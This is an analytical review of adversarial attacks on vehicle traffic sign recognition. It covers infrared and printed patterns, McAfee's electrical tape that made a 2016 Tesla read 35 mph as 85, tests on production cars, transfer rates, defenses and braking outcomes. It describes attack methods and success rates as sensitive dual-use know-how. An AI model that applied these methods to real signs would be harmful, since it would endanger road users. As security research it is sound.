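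On digital images of 53 kinds of sign, the best success rates ranged from 80% to 92% across four classifiers. The researchers then printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone. The patterns, computed on GTSRB-CNN, caused misclassification in 78.3% of cases on that network and in 43.3% to 51.7% on three others. The phone was only 0.5 to 1.5 meters from the paper, so these results are weak evidence of how the attack would work against a windshield camera. The researchers judged concealment by numerical measures of image similarity and did not test whether drivers notice the ring.

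### Which changes of class are hard

Two speed limit signs share a shape, a color scheme and often a digit, so an attacker has to change only a small part of the picture to make a model mistake one for the other. A stop sign and a speed limit sign differ in almost everything, so making a model confuse them should be harder, and simulations by Zimmer and colleagues support this. The simulated figures below are for near darkness, where the attack works best.

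| Change | Simulated, German signs | Simulated, American signs | Stationary camera, outdoors | Moving car, 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any speed limit to the lowest | 96.1% | 100% | 90% | 98.0% |
| Any speed limit to the highest | 99.9% | 100% | 80% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign to a speed limit | 76.4% | 98.5% | 100% | 84.5% |

The number of queries the program had to make to the classifier also differed. In these simulations with the German signs, the easiest change was turning a speed limit into the highest one, which would make a car speed up. It took 28 queries on average, compared with 128 to turn a speed limit into the lowest one and 376 to turn a stop sign into a speed limit.

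This order did not hold in the physical tests. Changing a stop sign into a speed limit worked in all ten attempts with a stationary camera outdoors, while changing a speed limit into a higher one worked in eight. Each figure comes from ten patterns for a single pair of signs, so the difference may be chance. At 10 km/h, the stop sign change succeeded in 96.3% of frames, compared with 93.7% for the change to a higher limit. The stop sign change was again the hardest of the three only at 30 km/h.

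Resemblance cannot be the whole explanation even in the simulations. An American stop sign looks nothing like an American speed limit sign, yet that change succeeded in 98.5% of cases, compared with 76.4% for the German pair. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the generally higher rates for American signs to that collection having fewer classes. The American results also come from LISA-CNN, which Pavlitska and colleagues found the easiest network to fool. The type of attack may also matter, because infrared light mainly adds red to the camera's picture, which seems a poor way to turn a red sign into a white one.

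Success rates vary among similar pairs of signs. At 2,000 lux, the program turned a simulated 30 or 70 km/h sign into a 20 in 99.3% of cases, but a 60 into a 20 in only 81.3%. The researchers also started from signs other than stop signs and speed limits. They changed a priority road sign into a yield sign, a road construction sign or a speed limit with a success rate of up to 98%, but reached at most 85% when starting from a yield sign.

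These results show that it is hard to get a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign with one kind of attack on one kind of model, but they are not enough to rank class pairs by difficulty in general. That would require testing the same attack on many pairs and several models, preferably detectors.

### Why a chosen class transfers worst

All the rates in the table above are for attacks that could query the model under attack. An attacker who faces an unknown system has to rely on transfer. The full results of Jia and colleagues' transfer test, with patterns computed on YOLO v5, show how much the goal of the attack matters:

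| Attack | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 95.0% | 95.4% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
| Untargeted misclassification | 99.8% | 100% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Targeted misclassification | 58.6% | 46.4% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Appearing | 54.7% | 28.2% | 11.9% | 19.7% |

The targeted pattern did almost as well as the hiding pattern in the road test on YOLO v5. The gap between them widened only when the researchers changed the detector.

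Jia and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of targeted attacks to the need to erase what makes a sign look like a 40 and also make it look like a 60. An untargeted attack only has to do the erasing, and a hiding attack only has to erase whatever makes the object look like a sign. Appearing attacks, which also have to imitate a class, transferred badly too. Printing and filming blur the details of a pattern, which harms imitation more than erasure.

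The way models learn also helps explain why an untargeted attack is more likely than a targeted one to work on several detectors. Any detector that reads 40 signs correctly must rely on some of the same features, such as the shape of the 4, so damaging those features is likely to disturb all of them. There is much less reason to expect two detectors to assign the same wrong class to a sign that no longer looks clearly like a 40 or a 60, because there are 49 wrong classes and the result depends on the details of each detector's structure and training. An untargeted attack succeeds with any of the 49, but a targeted attack needs one in particular.

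The similarity of the models matters too. Jia and colleagues point out that RetinaNet and CenterNet have very different architectures from YOLO v5. Their other explanation, that the two detectors have trouble with small, distant signs, does not fit their figures well. The rate for targeted attacks counts only frames in which the detector classified the clean sign correctly, so signs that were too distant to classify should already be excluded. CenterNet could also score 97.6% for hiding only if it had detected the clean sign in at least that share of all frames, so its 0% for the targeted attack must have another cause.

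Other studies provide little evidence on whether a pattern that makes one model assign the attacker's chosen class does the same on another model. Zimmer and colleagues argue that their patterns transfer well enough that an attacker does not need access to the car's classifier. They base this on tests in which untargeted attacks succeeded in 56% to 77% of cases on classifiers other than the one used to compute them, and hiding attacks succeeded in about 93% of cases on a second detector. They did not measure transfer for the three targeted scenarios. Ji and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, and Jia and colleagues did not try their targeted pattern on the production car.

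### Defenses

A common defense is adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training data. When Zimmer and colleagues tried it against untargeted infrared patterns, it lowered the attack's success rate from 95% to 63%. Smoothing the picture before classification did about as well. They then built a detector for their own attack. The detector counts the separate shapes on a sign, because the projected squares add many edges. With the detector, the attack's success rate was about 2% in pictures from a stationary camera and 25% in pictures from a moving car.

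*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) presents a defense that needs no attacked pictures. A vision-language model, which can describe images in words, writes descriptions of each class of sign, such as "Octagonal red sign; mandatory stop." A second model turns the descriptions and class names into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. While the sign classifier trains, one additional loss pulls its internal representation of each picture toward the description of the correct class. Another uses the similarity of the class names to teach the classifier which classes are related. The finished classifier runs without either language component and is no slower than before.

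The researchers tested four classifiers on two collections of signs, with attacks that used shadows, natural light and printed patches. The defense raised accuracy in every combination, while each of the nine other defenses lowered it in at least one. The largest gain against shadows was for ResNet-18 on the German signs, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 73.9%. To check whether the meaning of the descriptions mattered, the researchers replaced them with irrelevant text. ResNet-18's accuracy against shadows then fell by 6.4 percentage points instead of rising by 12.5.

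They also attached two printed bars to a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 meters. They ran the four classifiers on each photograph, which gave 16 classifications. With ordinary training 6 were correct, and with the new method 12 were. The road test supports the larger digital tests but adds little to them, because it used only four photographs of one sign at close range.

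The digital attacks were also transfer attacks. MohajerAnsari and colleagues computed them on the LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN baselines and tested them on four different classifiers. An attacker with access to one of the retrained classifiers could compute a pattern against it directly, but the researchers leave that test to future work.

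## What happened when misread signs were tried on production cars

Three teams have published tests in which they tried to make a production car misclassify a speed limit sign: researchers at the automotive supplier Harman in 2019, McAfee in 2020, and Jia and colleagues in 2022. In the Harman and McAfee tests, the car reported a specific wrong limit. Jia and colleagues report only that the correct limit did not appear.

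### Printed signs on a test track

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, extended the *DARTS* method of Sitawarin and colleagues. They had no access to the car's sign-recognition model, so they computed their patterns on classifiers they had trained on eight German speed limits. They left out other signs because most commercial systems of the time could not recognize them. They first guessed that fewer than 5% of the patterns would work on the car, so they might have had to print hundreds of full-size signs to find a few that worked.

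Morgulis and colleagues changed the *DARTS* method in two main ways. They generated new random views of the sign at every step, instead of once before the calculation began, so a calculation with 3,000 steps and 32 views per step covered 96,000 views. They also penalized any color in the pattern, as Pavlitska and colleagues did later.

To avoid printing hundreds of signs, the team first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen. Each candidate had a true limit and a target, such as a 50 km/h sign meant to be read as 100. The researchers photographed the screen from 7 to 15 meters away and from up to 45 degrees to either side, taking one picture of the altered sign and one of the clean sign at each position. The car's TSR worked only while the car was moving, so they instead labelled both pictures with a classifier that had not been used to compute the pattern.

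The researchers scored each candidate by the share of positions in which the classifier misread the altered sign, counting only positions where it read the clean sign correctly. About 100 scored above 0.9. The researchers chose from these by hand, looking for high scores and a range of visibility, and printed their selection at full size. They mention "a few dozen" promising candidates but do not say how many they printed.

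The score counted any wrong answer as a success. A 50 sign meant to be read as 100 could pass the screening even if the classifier always read it as 30. The screening therefore favored patterns that kept the classifier from reading the true limit, without checking whether it read the intended false one.

For the road test, the team placed altered and clean signs around a test track in Israel's Negev desert. They drove the car past them for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, varying its position in the lane, over several hours as the light changed. They recorded the TSR output from the car's data bus, the network that carries messages between its electronic units. The system reacted to altered signs in four ways.

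| Reaction of the car's system | How the researchers counted it | Effect on the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the true limit | Failure | Read correctly |
| Reported the target limit | Success | Misread |
| Did not react | Failure | Missing from the output |
| Froze for about a minute | Success | Unknown |

About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs produced the same reaction in almost every lap.

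This figure includes the freezes, so it is not the share of signs that changed class. Morgulis and colleagues did not expect the freezes and could not find their cause without access to the system's software. They counted a freeze as a success because it seriously disrupted the system, and compared it to a denial-of-service attack, which puts a computer system out of action. This is a reasonable way to measure disruption, but a freeze is not evidence that the system misclassified the sign. A freeze may also affect more than one sign, since a car travels between 500 meters and 1.2 kilometers in a minute at the speeds tested.

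The researchers counted "no reaction" as a failed attack because they considered ignoring an altered sign a valid way to deal with it. This makes sense for a system that recognizes tampering and discards the sign on purpose. But the driver still doesn't get the speed limit, and in a test of hiding attacks, the same outcome would count as a success.

The success rate depends heavily on which outcomes count as successes. Suppose, for illustration, that the team printed 20 signs, and the car read five as the target limit, froze at three, ignored four and read eight correctly. The researchers' method counts the five misreadings and the three freezes, which gives a success rate of 40%. Counting only changes of class would give 25%, and counting any disruption would give 60%. Morgulis and colleagues' text gives only the combined figure of about 40%, so the real rate for changes of class could be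 anywhere below that.

Their list of reactions also doesn't include a wrong limit other than the target, such as the car reading a 50 sign as 30 instead of 100. If this never happened, the result is surprising, because patterns that aim at one class usually transfer badly. The system may have discarded uncertain readings. If so, a pattern that hid the true limit but did not imitate the target well enough would have produced no reaction.

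The 40% also applies only to signs that had passed the screening. An attacker with similar equipment could screen signs too, so the figure is realistic for such an attacker. But it may be based on few signs, and the team tested only one car, which they do not name. They also do not report whether the signs that worked were the more conspicuous ones.

The consistency between laps is probably the most important result for an attacker, because a sign that fools a car at different speeds and in different light does not depend on one favorable camera frame. An attacker could expect such a sign to work on most passes by the same model of car, provided the software had not changed.

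### Tape on a 35 mph sign

The second team found a much simpler alteration. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work that began with a webcam and a classifier in a laboratory. Carefully designed stickers made the classifier read a stop sign as "Added Lane". The researchers then switched to speed limit signs because cars of the time did not use stop signs to control functions such as braking. Stickers on a 35 mph sign made the classifier read 45, but randomly placed stickers did not cause a misreading.

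The researchers then tried stickers on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both of which used a Mobileye camera with the EyeQ3 chip. The stickers worked almost immediately, but the car displayed 85 rather than the 45 seen in the laboratory examples. To find out when the effect would stop, the researchers went from four stickers to a single strip of black electrical tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3. The car still displayed 85.

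The tape makes the 3 look more like an 8, which probably explains the result better than any weakness the car shares with the laboratory classifier. The researchers also found the single strip by trial and error on the car, not by calculation. The test is therefore strong evidence that a small change to a digit can make a production car report a different limit, but weak evidence that computed patterns transfer to such cars. McAfee calls the result a targeted misclassification, but its account does not show that anyone chose 85 before the car displayed it.

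The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) reports that the team tested the Model X 125 times over four days with various arrangements of stickers. They used the single strip of tape in 43 of these runs, and the camera read 85 in 25 of them, or 58%. If the runs were independent, this result is compatible with a true rate between about 43% and 72%. The article does not break down the other 18 runs, so some may have ended with no limit on the display instead of the correct one.

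McAfee's 58% is the share of passes in which one alteration worked. The Harman team's 40% is the share of signs that worked, and those signs did so on almost every pass. The higher percentage therefore doesn't mean that the tape was the more effective attack.

### From a wrong number to a higher speed

The McAfee test is the only one of the three in which the researchers checked how the misreading affected the car's speed. The driver of these Teslas could double-tap the cruise control lever to set the cruising speed to the limit Speed Assist had detected.

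*Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* (Stumpf, 2020) describes how, in McAfee's demonstration, the slowly moving car reads the taped sign and displays 85. The driver then switches on cruise control, and the car accelerates. According to The Register, the driver brakes at about 50 mph, so the common description of a Tesla speeding up to 85 gives the cruise control's target speed, which the car didn't reach.

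Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, reports that the attack worked only when the driver passed the sign and switched on cruise control in a certain order. McAfee adds that it seemed to work only with the first version of the cruise control, and only after a double tap. This is probably because the double tap copied the displayed limit into the cruise control. Passing an altered sign with cruise control already on would then have changed the display but not the set speed.

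The camera misread the taped sign in just over half the runs. A McAfee spokesperson told The Register that whenever it did, the cruise control adopted the wrong target speed. The software evidently did not reject a limit of 85 as implausible, even though the car was moving slowly.

The researchers also tried the attack on a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, which did not misread the sign. McAfee calls this testing "very limited" and does not give the number of runs. Even three runs would be informative, because a camera as easy to fool as the old one would avoid reading the sign as 85 in all three only about 7% of the time. But the researchers had found the strip by experimenting on the old camera, so a similar search on the new one might still find another alteration that works.

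Mobileye told McAfee that its newer cameras handled such cases. Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review. Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable. Other manufacturers, including Audi, Mazda and Nissan, had also used the EyeQ3, but he found no sign that anyone had run the test on their cars. Each manufacturer decides how its cars use a camera's readings, so the same misreading could have affected those cars differently or not at all.

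### Would a person misread the tape too?

Mobileye dismissed the findings, CBS News reported in *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company did not regard the test as an adversarial attack because stickers on signs "can confuse a human eye."

The argument is plausible for a driver who only glances at the sign, because the tape does make the 3 resemble an 8. Gizmodo accepted that the argument might apply to the larger stickers that partly covered the digit, but doubted that it applied to the tape, citing McAfee's remark that many people who saw the taped sign did not realize anyone had altered it. McAfee did not report which number those people read, so the remark does not settle the question. Mobileye cited no test of human drivers.

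Drivers also do more than read the digits. Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* argues that nearly all drivers would at least consider that the sign might be a mistake. A driver who reads 85 on a road with a 35 mph limit can see houses, junctions and the speed of other traffic, and will probably look again. This seems the best answer to Mobileye, because even if people misread the digit as often as the camera does, they have other information to correct the error. The Tesla in the demonstration either had no such information or did not use it.

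Mobileye also argued that the camera was designed to support human drivers, and that autonomous vehicles would also rely on other data, such as crowdsourced maps. These points affect how dangerous the misreading was, but not whether it happened. For example, a car could detect that a reading of 85 was wrong if its map showed a limit of 35.

The tape made the car display a limit 50 mph too high, whether or not people would also have misread the sign. Mobileye told McAfee that its newer cameras deal with such cases. If that is true, a camera can be made to read the sign correctly even where some people might not.

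### Two altered signs and a 2021 car

Jia and colleagues tested a newer car but recorded less about its response. The car, a 2021 model they do not name, displayed 40 after passing a clean sign, but not after passing the sign with the hiding pattern or the one with the untargeted misclassification pattern. They report one outcome per sign and do not state how many times they drove past.

The absence of the correct speed limit counted as a success for both patterns. That is the right criterion for a hiding attack, but it does not show that the car misread the sign.

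The two failures could also have happened by chance. If the 2021 car failed as often as the MG ZS in the study Hyde reported, one time in four, it would fail twice in a row by chance about one time in 16. The patterns probably had an effect, but a few more passes would have made this much more certain.

Jia and colleagues also don't report driving past a control sign with random marks of the same size and contrast as their patterns, so it is unclear whether the car failed because of the computed pattern or because the sign looked damaged. McAfee made this comparison with its laboratory classifier and found that random stickers had no effect.

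Jia and colleagues report success rates above 90% for YOLO v5 in a "real-road driving test." The test on the 2021 car produced no success rate.

The researchers report no test of their targeted pattern on the car. The two patterns they tried were the ones that had transferred best to other detectors in the laboratory. The targeted pattern would have been a more demanding test but a more informative one, because a 60 on the display would have been clear evidence of a misread sign, whereas a blank display has several possible causes.

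### What newer tests add

No test published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have made a production car mistake a real sign for a different one. The two confirmed cases of a car reading a specific wrong speed limit therefore still involve cars built in 2019 or earlier. Wang and colleagues tested four newer cars in 2024, but only with hiding attacks.

Researchers have continued to study misclassification, but on models rather than production cars. In the American version of their "acceleration" scenario, Zimmer and colleagues started from limits of 25, 30 and 35 mph and targeted 45 mph, the highest limit in their data. The increase was therefore 10 to 20 mph, compared with 50 mph in the McAfee test. MohajerAnsari and colleagues also tested their altered 35 mph sign only on classifiers.

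In the November 2026 newsletter *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, Laskov (2026) recommends Sandeep Gupta and Roberto Passerone's review of attacks on vehicle vision systems, and mentions an example in which a flashlight causes a 30 km/h sign to be read as 80. Laskov does not specify whether the light fooled a production car or a model in a laboratory, so this is not yet evidence that a production car mistook one sign for another.

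The closest recent test on production cars used an appearing attack. Ma and colleagues placed their disguised patterns in front of cars from two leading brands and beside the cars' path, and drove past ten times in each scenario. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign where there was no such sign. The overall success rate was 97%, which would fit a single failure in 30 or 40 passes. After each pass, the researchers drove the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear, so that they would not count an earlier detection again. Morgulis and colleagues describe no such precaution for their laps. If their car stored signs by location, it might have repeated an earlier reading, which would make the results look more consistent than they were.

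Ma and colleagues tested patterns that made production cars report a particular class almost every time. This weakens the idea that imitating a chosen class is too difficult on a system whose internals are unknown. Turning a 40 into a 60 adds a further difficulty, though. Ma and colleagues could design the whole pattern freely, whereas an attacker altering a real sign has to overcome the original digits while keeping the sign readable to drivers.

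## What a car does after a wrong sign and after a missing one

The danger of an altered sign depends on the sign's instruction and how the car uses the reading. Suppose a car on a 50 km/h road approaches either a 30 km/h sign or a stop sign. The table compares the effects of hiding each sign from the car with those of making the car read it as an 80 km/h limit. It assumes that the attack works throughout the approach and that nothing else corrects the error.

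| Use of the reading | 30 sign hidden | 30 sign misread as 80 | Stop sign hidden | Stop sign misread as 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icon only | Display stays at 50 | Display changes to 80 | No stop icon | No stop icon, display changes to 80 |
| Speed warning | Silent up to 50 | Silent up to 80 | Unchanged, silent up to 50 | Silent up to 80 |
| Cruise control that obeys signs | Continues at 50 | Speeds up to 80 | Does not stop | Does not stop, may speed up |
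| Automated driving | Plans for 50 | Plans for up to 80 | Drives through | Drives through, possibly faster |

In a car that warns the driver about speeding, hiding the 30 sign and making the car misread it have the same effect at first. A driver who continues at 50 gets no warning in either case. The misreading does more harm only if the driver speeds up.

### A hidden limit leaves the old one in force

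A car that misses a new speed limit sign normally keeps the previous limit. Hiding the sign therefore has the same result as making the car misread it as the old limit. A misclassification attack can also make the car read the sign as any other limit the system recognizes.

Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car has (50/30)² = 2.8 times as much energy at 50 km/h as at 30, and (80/30)² = 7.1 times as much at 80. Braking distance grows by the same factors. Braking firmly at 6 m/s², a car needs about 6 meters to stop from 30 km/h, 16 meters from 50 and 41 meters from 80, not counting reaction time. After 20 meters of braking from 80, it would still be doing 57 km/h, faster than the car with the hidden sign was going before it braked.

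A car that misses a hidden 30 km/h sign is already doing 50 km/h when it enters the zone, whereas a car that misreads the sign as 80 km/h still has to speed up. Going from 50 to 80 km/h at a gentle 1.5 m/s² takes about 100 meters, which gives the driver time to react.

Hiding can also be the more dangerous attack. Suppose a car leaves a motorway with a limit of 120 km/h by an exit with a limit of 60. If an attack hides the exit sign, the car still applies the limit of 120, whereas misreading the sign as 80 makes it slow to 80. The car's kinetic energy at 120 is 4 times what it would be at 60, compared with 1.8 times at 80. In a bend with a radius of 100 meters, a car at 80 needs a sideways acceleration of 4.9 m/s², which is uncomfortable but possible on a dry road. At 120 it needs 11.1 m/s², which is more than ordinary tires can provide.

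When a sign lowers the speed limit, misreading it is worse than hiding it only if the false limit is higher than the old one. An attacker who can choose what the sign is misread as will choose a high limit, but an untargeted attack may cause a milder error than hiding the sign would. When a sign raises the limit, hiding it only keeps the car at the old, lower limit.

### Stop signs and the cars that act on them

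Hiding a stop sign and making a car misread it as a speed limit both remove the instruction to stop, so misreading adds only the hazard of the false limit. Zimmer and colleagues argue that misreading a stop sign as a 50 limit, or the reverse, is a greater hazard than merely disrupting the system. But on a road where the limit is already 50, a false 50 changes nothing. A false 80 could make the car cross the junction faster.

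Either attack can make a car run a stop sign only if the car would otherwise have stopped by itself. Some Teslas can stop by themselves, using the *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* feature. Tesla's British website lists the feature as available in beta under active supervision, but Tesla's page for the United Arab Emirates, *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, still listed it as "upcoming" in March 2026.

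As of January 2026, the electric carmaker Rivian's driving assistant, Universal Hands-Free, did not stop at stop signs, according to release notes from Rivian (2026). It might show a notification, but the driver had to brake. The assistant also did not change its set speed when the speed limit changed, so a misread limit would not have made the car speed up. According to *Universal Hands-Free 2.0 Arrives In Q3 With Stop Light Response*, an article on the enthusiast site RivianTrackr, a version planned for the third quarter of 2026 would respond to stop signs.

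A painted stop line could stop a Tesla even if its camera misses or misreads the stop sign. According to Tesla's manual, the car also stops for road markings at an intersection, and at the end of a T-junction if the map shows one. But the manual warns that even the latest maps do not include every stop sign.

The opposite error, misreading another sign as a stop sign, could stop the car where it should keep moving. The driver normally confirms that the car should continue through an intersection by briefly pressing the accelerator. At a stop sign, this confirmation has no effect until the car has stopped.

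### Which misreadings are dangerous

Some wrong classes hardly matter. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, give two examples of errors that their models often made. Misreading a 20 limit as 70 could make a car speed, whereas misreading "School Crossing" as "Cycles Crossing" still tells the driver to watch out. They rate every possible confusion on a scale from 0, for no safety risk, to 2, for a possible serious accident. These are some of their ratings for German signs:

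| True sign | Misread as | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Limit 60 | Limit 120 | 2 |
| Limit 120 | Limit 60 | 2 |
| Stop | Limit 60 | 2 |
| Limit 60 | Danger | 1 |
| Stop | Danger | 0 |
| Stop | Go right | 0 |

The zero severity ratings for misread stop signs are hard to defend, because a car that reads "Danger" misses the order to stop, just like a car that reads 60. The researchers are also inconsistent, since they rate a stop sign misread as "Front or Right" at 1 in a second collection of signs. They list a system that produces no output as a possible failure but do not rate its severity, so the scale cannot show whether a misread sign is worse than a hidden one.

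The scale shows how much the choice of class matters. Gao and colleagues attacked digital images of signs without aiming at a particular wrong class. The accuracy of their best network, EfficientNetB0, fell from 98% to 55%. Of the roughly 2,800 images it misread, only 118, or 4%, were level 2 errors. For their weakest network, AlexNet, the share was 16%. An attacker who can choose the wrong class would choose one that leads to a dangerous error.

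Gao and colleagues use the ratings to combine three networks in what they call an N-version system. They give errors at levels 0, 1 and 2 scores of 0, 1 and 10. Each network's risk score is the sum of its error scores divided by the number of test images. The system adds up the networks' probabilities for each class, giving more weight to networks with lower risk scores. On 6,315 images without an attack, the combination made 11 level 2 errors, compared with 17 for the best single network, and the risk score fell from 0.031 to 0.021. The researchers report that the approach also improved safety under attack. However, they chose the score of 10 themselves, and a different number would change the weights.

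A falsely low limit can be dangerous too, which is why misreading 120 as 60 also gets a 2. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists "sudden-braking", speeding up and ignoring signs as scenarios an attacker could design. Hiding a speed limit sign cannot cause this kind of braking, because the car keeps following the old limit.

The main danger is to the traffic behind. If two cars are travelling at 120 km/h and the first brakes hard, a second driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard needs a gap of 50 meters to avoid a collision. A cruise control that slows gently to a lower limit would be much less dangerous, as would European speed assistance, which the driver can override.

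### What can prevent the harm

The driver is the most obvious safeguard. McAfee's researchers told The Register that the driver of their accelerating Tesla would probably notice and brake. They said collision avoidance, and possibly following distance, could also help prevent a crash. These were opinions and not test results.

Drivers may notice a wrong icon on the display more easily than a missing one. An 80 that appears on a residential street changes the display and does not fit the surroundings. If the car misses a 30 sign, the display still shows 50, which was correct a moment earlier. The attack studies discussed so far cannot confirm this because they tested cars and models, not whether drivers notice errors on the display.

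A driver who expects the car to brake by itself would find it even harder to notice a missing stop icon. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking, the driver has to realize about 37 meters before the stop line that the car will not stop.

Map data can correct both kinds of error, but a hidden sign is easier to correct. Suppose the map shows the true limit of 30. If the camera reports no sign, the software can use the map's limit, but if it reports 80, the software has to choose between the two. The European priority for physical signs would favor the misread 80.

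It is unclear how many cars check the camera's reading against a map. In their study of production cars, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that 12 of the 13 brands with traffic sign recognition combine the camera with other sources. This is weak evidence, because it rests on what the brands' websites and manuals mention.

Maps can introduce errors in the speed limit a car displays, as well as correct them. They evidently affect the limit that Teslas display, since Tesla's manual lists incorrect or outdated map limits among the causes of errors in its *Speed Assist* function. According to the manual, the car may also show the limit of an adjacent road, for example by mistaking a surface street for a nearby highway.

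Even an accurate map may not prevent unnecessary braking. Zimmer and colleagues expect that a car that reads a speed limit of 20 where its map shows 80 "will likely brake", though they did not test this on a car. Braking would be cautious, but it would also be what the attacker wants.

Software can also reject a reading that seems implausible, such as a jump from 50 to 80 in a town. If it then keeps the old limit, the effect is the same as if the sign had been hidden. In the example of the 30 sign, this reduces the car's kinetic energy from 7.1 times to 2.8 times what it would be at the correct speed. An attacker who expects such a check could aim for a more plausible reading of 60, which gives 4 times the energy.

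Voting can have the same effect. With three networks and a simple majority vote, the system produces no output if all three disagree. (In their experiment, Gao and colleagues used AlexNet's answer in such cases.)

Surrounding traffic limits the effects of some errors and worsens those of others. If a car misreads a speed limit as 80, cruise control that keeps its distance will not let it reach that speed behind a car doing 30. But if a car slows suddenly for a false limit of 20, traffic behind it raises the risk of a collision.

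### Simulated drives past altered signs

Simulations can show whether an error in the camera images changes how a car drives. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tests this for hidden stop signs. Ningfei Wang also led the later study of production cars.

The team printed altered stop signs, filmed them from 45 to 4 meters away, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each stretch of the approach. They then randomly deleted stop sign detections in a driving simulator to match those rates. The remaining detections went to an object tracker and then to the software that plans and controls the car's movement. The simulated car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

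The team tested five combinations of a published attack and a detector. The most effective one hid the sign in 71% of frames, but none of the five made the car cross the stop line. In every case the tracker had registered the sign while the car still had room to brake. For example, the car needed about 15 meters to stop at 30 mph. One attack on YOLO v3 hid the sign reasonably well at longer range, but the detector still found it in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 meters.

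A car has to detect a stop sign while it is still far enough away to brake for it, but it can recognize a speed limit sign in the last few meters and still show the correct limit on time.

The researchers used this to design stronger attacks. They computed the patterns only for the distances that affect braking, and corrected how often each sign size appears in the calculation. A sign of real size L at distance D has size s = Lf/D in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, a car takes twice as long to go from 40 to 20 meters away as from 20 to 10, although the sign's image doubles in size both times. The number of frames at a given size is therefore proportional to 1/s². Earlier attacks had treated all sizes as equally common.

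With both changes, the simulated car ran the stop sign in the following shares of runs. With the original patterns, the share was 0% in every case.

| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 100% | – | – |
| YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The dashes mark speeds at which the car did not always stop even for an unaltered sign. The 10% also required an extra term in the loss.

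The original patterns' zero success rates depend on how hard the car brakes. In another test with YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the original attack never worked when the car could brake at 6 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², it made the car run the sign in 20% or 50% of trials, depending on the tracker's settings. Gentler braking increases the stopping distance from about 20 meters to 36, so the car has to recognize the sign from farther away, where the attack is more effective.

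The results probably also give a rough idea of what happens when a detector misclassifies a stop sign. If the detector labels it as a speed limit sign in some frames, the tracker receives no stop sign detection in those frames, just as if the detector had missed the sign. This assumes that the tracker tracks the two classes separately. The simulation also leaves out any effect of the false speed limit on the car's speed.

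An attack can be dangerous even if it hides a sign for only part of the car's approach. Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, drove a simulated car toward a stop sign at 85 km/h. It stopped about 4 meters before an unaltered sign but about 10 meters past an altered one, because the detector recognized the altered sign too late.

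The researchers' car braked with constant force once it detected the sign. They then made the braking depend on speed and distance, using a = v²/(2d), where a is the deceleration needed to stop within distance d from speed v. With this change, the car stopped about 7 meters before the altered sign. When they added a side camera that triggered full braking, it stopped about 3 meters before the sign.

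The researchers report only one stopping position for each of these cases, and 85 km/h is much faster than the speeds Wang and colleagues chose as typical for roads with stop signs. Harder braking also helps only if the car reads the sign correctly at some point during its approach.

The rest of the driving software can also override a camera error. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, placed printed patches in simulated streets to make three driving programs stop or steer wrongly. The patches acted directly on the networks that plan the car's movement, rather than altering the meaning of signs. Attacks that stopped the car often worked across programs, but steering attacks had to be adapted to each one. Two of the programs, for example, ignore the network's planned path if it strays too far from the next GPS point on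 the route, and steer toward that point instead.

A check like this would not catch a false command to stop, because the car stays on its route. It may also miss a falsely low speed limit or a false stop sign. Ma and colleagues made a simulated car stop for a nonexistent stop sign. They reported whether it stopped, but not how hard it braked or what happened to the traffic behind it.

None of these four simulation studies gave the car a false speed limit. The best evidence that a misread limit can make a car speed up is still McAfee's test on the 2016 Teslas.

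## How sign memory changes the odds of hiding a sign

In the simulated drives, an attack that hid a stop sign in 71% of frames never made the car run it, because the car's tracker kept the sign in memory between detections. Three of the four production cars that Wang and colleagues tested keep a sign in memory for much longer, until they have passed it. This should make it harder to hide a sign from these cars and easier to make them register one that isn't there. How much harder hiding becomes depends largely on how long a car must detect a sign before storing it, which nobody has measured on these cars.

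### Voting, tracking and spatial memorization

Frame voting is the simplest way to combine readings over time. The software checks the last few frames, say nine, and accepts a sign if it appears in most of them. This removes isolated errors, but it helps an attacker whose attack succeeds in most frames. If an attack hides the sign in a random 80% of frames, the sign will appear in at least five of nine frames only about 2% of the time. A single vote therefore raises the attack's success rate from 80% to about 98%, although a car that votes repeatedly as it approaches has more chances to detect the sign.

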